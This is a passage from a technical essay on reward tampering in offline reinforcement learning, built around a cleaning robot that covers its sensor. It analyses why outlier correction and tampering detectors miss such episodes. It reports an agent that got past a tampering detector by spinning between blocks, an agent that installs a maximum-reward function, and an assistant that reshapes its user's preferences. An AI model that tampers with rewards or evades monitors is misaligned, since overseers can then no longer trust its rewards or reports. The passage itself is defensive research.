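With exact worst-case labels, every episode has a label of 10 at the dock, so at that target the model covers its sensor in 1 percent of episodes, the same rate as in the log. In practice, Tang and colleagues approximate the worst case with a regression that penalises overestimates 99 times as heavily as underestimates. This would give covering a label of about 10.8, slightly above honest cleaning, so an operator who used the highest label in the log as the target would still get a covered sensor. If the cloth never fell off, the worst case would be 20 and the method would give no protection.

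### Tampering that does not look like an error

The Robust Decision Transformer, which outscored an ordinary decision transformer on logs with random errors, replaces rewards that don't fit the rest of the log. The network predicts each reward from the recent history, the return-to-go, the state and the action. Let δ be the size of its error on one reward. During training, that reward counts with a weight of

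w = exp(−β δ²)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. With β = 1, a reward that the network predicts exactly has a weight of 1. An error of 1 reduces the weight to 0.37, and an error of 3 reduces it to about 0.0001.

The program also keeps track of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the errors, and computes a z-score for each reward:

z = (δ − μ) / σ

If z is greater than ζσ, where ζ is usually about 5, the program permanently replaces the logged reward with the network's prediction and recalculates the returns-to-go. The more common version compares z with 5 directly, which gives the same result for the robot's log below. Xu and colleagues assume that errors on correct data become consistent after enough training, so that false data stand out.

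Random errors stand out because nothing in the episode predicts them, but rewards after successful tampering are easy to predict. Once the robot has covered its sensor, every tile brings a reward of 1 until the cloth comes off. The return-to-go makes prediction even easier. If 18 tiles remain and the return-to-go is 18, every remaining reward must be 1. A network that has learned this makes no error on the false rewards, so they keep their full weight and the program doesn't change them.

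The outcome could be different early in training. The network might have learned that scrubbing earns a reward of 1 and driving over dirt earns 0, but not that the cloth changes this. It would have an error of 1 on each of the 1,700 false rewards and no error on the other 198,300. The mean error would be 0.0085 and the standard deviation about 0.092, so each false reward would have a z-score of about 10.8. The program would replace them all with 0, and every tampered episode would get its true return of 2.

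A developer can't rely on this, because the correction would have to start after the network had learned the ordinary rewards but before it had learned the exception. Finding the right moment would require already knowing about the exception. The test also gets weaker as tampering becomes more common, because frequent errors raise the standard deviation. In this simplified case, the test would miss the false rewards once they made up a fifth of the log, even if the network never learned to predict them.

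The Robust Decision Transformer also corrects actions. The robot pulls the cloth in only 1 percent of episodes, so a network that does not yet use the return token at the dock would treat the pull as an error. The program might then replace the pull with driving away, which would remove the tampering by accident. But the same rule could also remove a rare but correct action, such as picking up the key in Chen and colleagues' key-and-door task.

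### When a developer misses some tampered episodes

Suppose a developer checks episodes against reliable evidence and finds 90 of the 100 tampered ones, missing one in ten at each false return. The developer relabels those 90 with their true return of 2. That leaves nine episodes with a false return of 20 and one with a false return of 10.

At a target of 20, a perfectly trained model still covers its sensor every time, because all nine examples with that return involve covering it. At a target of 10, the rate falls to 1 in 991, or about 0.1 percent. The next table shows the result when a program picks its target from the top 5 percent of returns. In the row for 99 percent, the one missed episode has a recorded return of 20.

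| Tampered episodes found | False returns of 20 left | Tampering at target 10 | Tampering with top 5% | Tampering at target 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 1% | 18.8% | 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% | Undetermined |

Finding 90 percent of the tampering therefore makes the percentile rule about ten times safer but doesn't help at a target of 20. If a detector has a 99 percent chance of finding each tampered episode, independently of the others, it has only about a 40 percent chance of finding all 90 with a recorded return of 20. To have a 95 percent chance of finding them all, it would need about a 99.94 percent chance of finding each one.

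A real network may learn much less from nine episodes than from 90. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from imperfect training, and that limit becomes ten times looser because the fraction of the log at a return of 20 is ten times smaller. Distinguishing 20 from 10 also lowers the average loss at the dock by only about 0.005 with nine episodes left, compared with about 0.028 in the original log. If the network treated the two returns alike, it would cover its sensor in about 1 percent of episodes at either target.

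However, training repeats each episode many times, and a large network can memorise nine distinctive sequences. Methods that give extra weight to high returns, such as the one by Nguyen and colleagues, would increase the influence of those nine. The proposed gridworld test could measure how many missed episodes are enough to leave the tampering in place, by keeping one, three, nine or 30 episodes with a false return of 20 in the log.

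### Detectors that pass their tests

Missed episodes may also have something in common. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect apples in a simulated three-dimensional world that stored each agent's reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. The researchers also trained a network to detect tampering and tested it on an agent that had supplied none of its training data. The network detected all of that agent's tampering.

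They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering, and ended an episode whenever the detector's estimated probability of tampering exceeded one half. The agent eventually got around this by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, instead of moving one straight to its target position. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

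A detector built after the log was recorded can't have affected the tampering in it. But if the detector was already running while the behaviour policy was learning, the log may contain mainly tampering that the detector misses. Using that detector to clean the log would find little, and the developer might conclude that the log was free of tampering. A second detector that relies on different evidence would be a better check.

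### The cost of false alarms

A more sensitive detector would miss fewer tampered episodes but flag more honest ones. If it caught 90 tampered episodes and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the honest ones, 495 of the 585 flagged episodes would be honest. Deleting all 585 would do little harm if the wrong flags were random, since about 940 honest runs with ten clean tiles would remain.

The detector's mistakes are unlikely to be random if it treats high returns as suspicious. If it flagged every return of 10 or more, the flagged episodes would include all 100 tampered ones and all 990 of the best honest ones. Deleting the flagged episodes would leave the log with no examples of cleaning ten tiles. Giving them all a return of −100 would be just as wasteful.

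False alarms do much less harm when the developer can measure the true return of a flagged episode, because an honest episode then keeps its return and the developer loses only the time spent checking. Checking the 100 episodes with the highest recorded returns would find all 90 episodes with a recorded return of 20, whereas a random sample of 100 would contain one tampered episode on average.

Even if every hack is detected, a language model may still learn to hack. Azarbal and colleagues found that training on honest solutions can teach a model to hack if those solutions contain the kind of reasoning that leads to hacks.

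### When the observations are false

Rerunning the reward function on a covered sensor's readings gives 20 again. A more advanced program with only the log would have a more basic problem, because the readings in the tampered episodes could mean either that the cloth hid the dirt or that it somehow cleaned the floor. People can rule out the second explanation because they know about cloths and sensors, but that knowledge doesn't come from the rewards.

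*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proves that if any kind of corruption is possible, no learner can guarantee a loss less than half the worst learner's. For any environment with true rewards between 0 and 1 and any process that corrupts them, there is a second environment in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. A learner sees the same data in both, so it must act the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

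The paper's example is a house robot that gets the maximum reward in the shower because water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot could suspect the shower reward and bake cakes instead, but without more information, the reward for cakes might equally be the false one.

An agent can settle in a corrupt state even if it knows that corruption is rare and treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. The paper shows this with environments in which at most two states have false rewards and many others offer high true rewards. With 100 states open to corruption, the agent can lose an average of 0.99 per step, when the most it could earn is 1. These are worst cases for an agent that collects its own data, but a learner with a fixed log is in no better position, because it can't revisit a state to check.

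Knowledge of the task can help a developer spot false returns, but using it to relabel them can make the tampering worse. The robot's battery lasts for ten tiles, so a return of 20 must be false. If the developer capped every return at 10, the 90 episodes with a recorded return of 20 would join the 1,000 with a recorded return of 10. The tampering rate at a target of 10 would then rise from 1 to 9.2 percent. Deleting every episode with an impossible return would be much safer.

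Relabeling can leave the tampering in place if the agent was also able to tamper with the source of the new rewards. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, which installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. Relabeling the log with the installed function would give every episode the maximum return. The developer would need a copy of the original reward function that the agent had never been able to access.

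Human judgements can have the same problem. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that changes its user's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. If a developer asked that user to rescore the old episodes, the new scores would reflect the changed preferences. Scores from other people, or from the user before using the assistant, would be better evidence.

A developer who finds the true returns should usually still leave the false sensor readings in the log. If the robot covers its sensor after deployment, the network will receive the same false readings, so it needs training examples that pair them with a low return. Replacing the readings with accurate ones would make the training data differ from what the robot encounters.

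### Feedback from outside the tampered episode

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If covering the sensor falsifies the reward, every reward the agent measures with the sensor covered is false, and the agent has no other measurements to check them against. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proposes decoupled feedback, in which an agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a house robot in the kitchen could ask someone how good it is to stand in the shower.

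The paper proves that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can learn about each state from either at least one place known to be safe or more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could give false information. In the second case, a majority vote is always right because at most q of the votes are wrong. The proof also assumes that the agent can reach every place and that the places giving correct information agree.

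For the cleaning robot, the safe place could be a laboratory where staff review camera footage. Without one, the developer might compare the robot's own sensor with a camera and a second robot that inspects the floor afterwards. If at most one of the three can be wrong about any tile, two matching answers are enough. If the robot can cover its own sensor and block the camera, two sources can be wrong, so q is 2 and the developer needs at least five sources.

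Uesato and colleagues turn the idea into a training method. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other for its overall consequences. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely, depending on its score. They prove that this removes the incentive to tamper if tampering adds the same amount to the score no matter which action the supervisor is judging.

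Suppose a supervisor would give 10 for leaving the dock and 2 for covering the sensor, and covering the sensor adds 18 to any score recorded in the same episode. If the supervisor always scored the action the robot took, covering would get 20 and leaving 10. If the scored action is instead independent of the action taken, and the robot covers its sensor in 1 percent of episodes, the tampering adds an average of 0.18 to both scores. Covering then averages 2.18 and leaving 10.18, which preserves the true difference of 8.

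The method worked well in the apple-collecting task:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row could not raise its reward by moving the blocks, so its 6 percent is probably the rate of accidental contact. Comparing the two approval methods gives the best evidence for decoupling, because the methods differ only in which action gets the score. But the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, and Uesato and colleagues leave open how to get accurate scores in practice. They also consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings.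 For example, an action could raise only its own scores.

They did not test return-conditioned models, and left tampering incentives in imitation learning for future work. A return-conditioned model would also need the scores for each action to be averaged before training, much as ESPER averages returns. On average, in one of every 10,000 episodes of the robot example, the robot would cover its sensor and the supervisor would also happen to score covering. That score would be 2 + 18 = 20, which no other action would receive. A model trained on the individual scores would therefore still cover its sensor when given a target of 20. Averaging would replace that 20 with 2.18.
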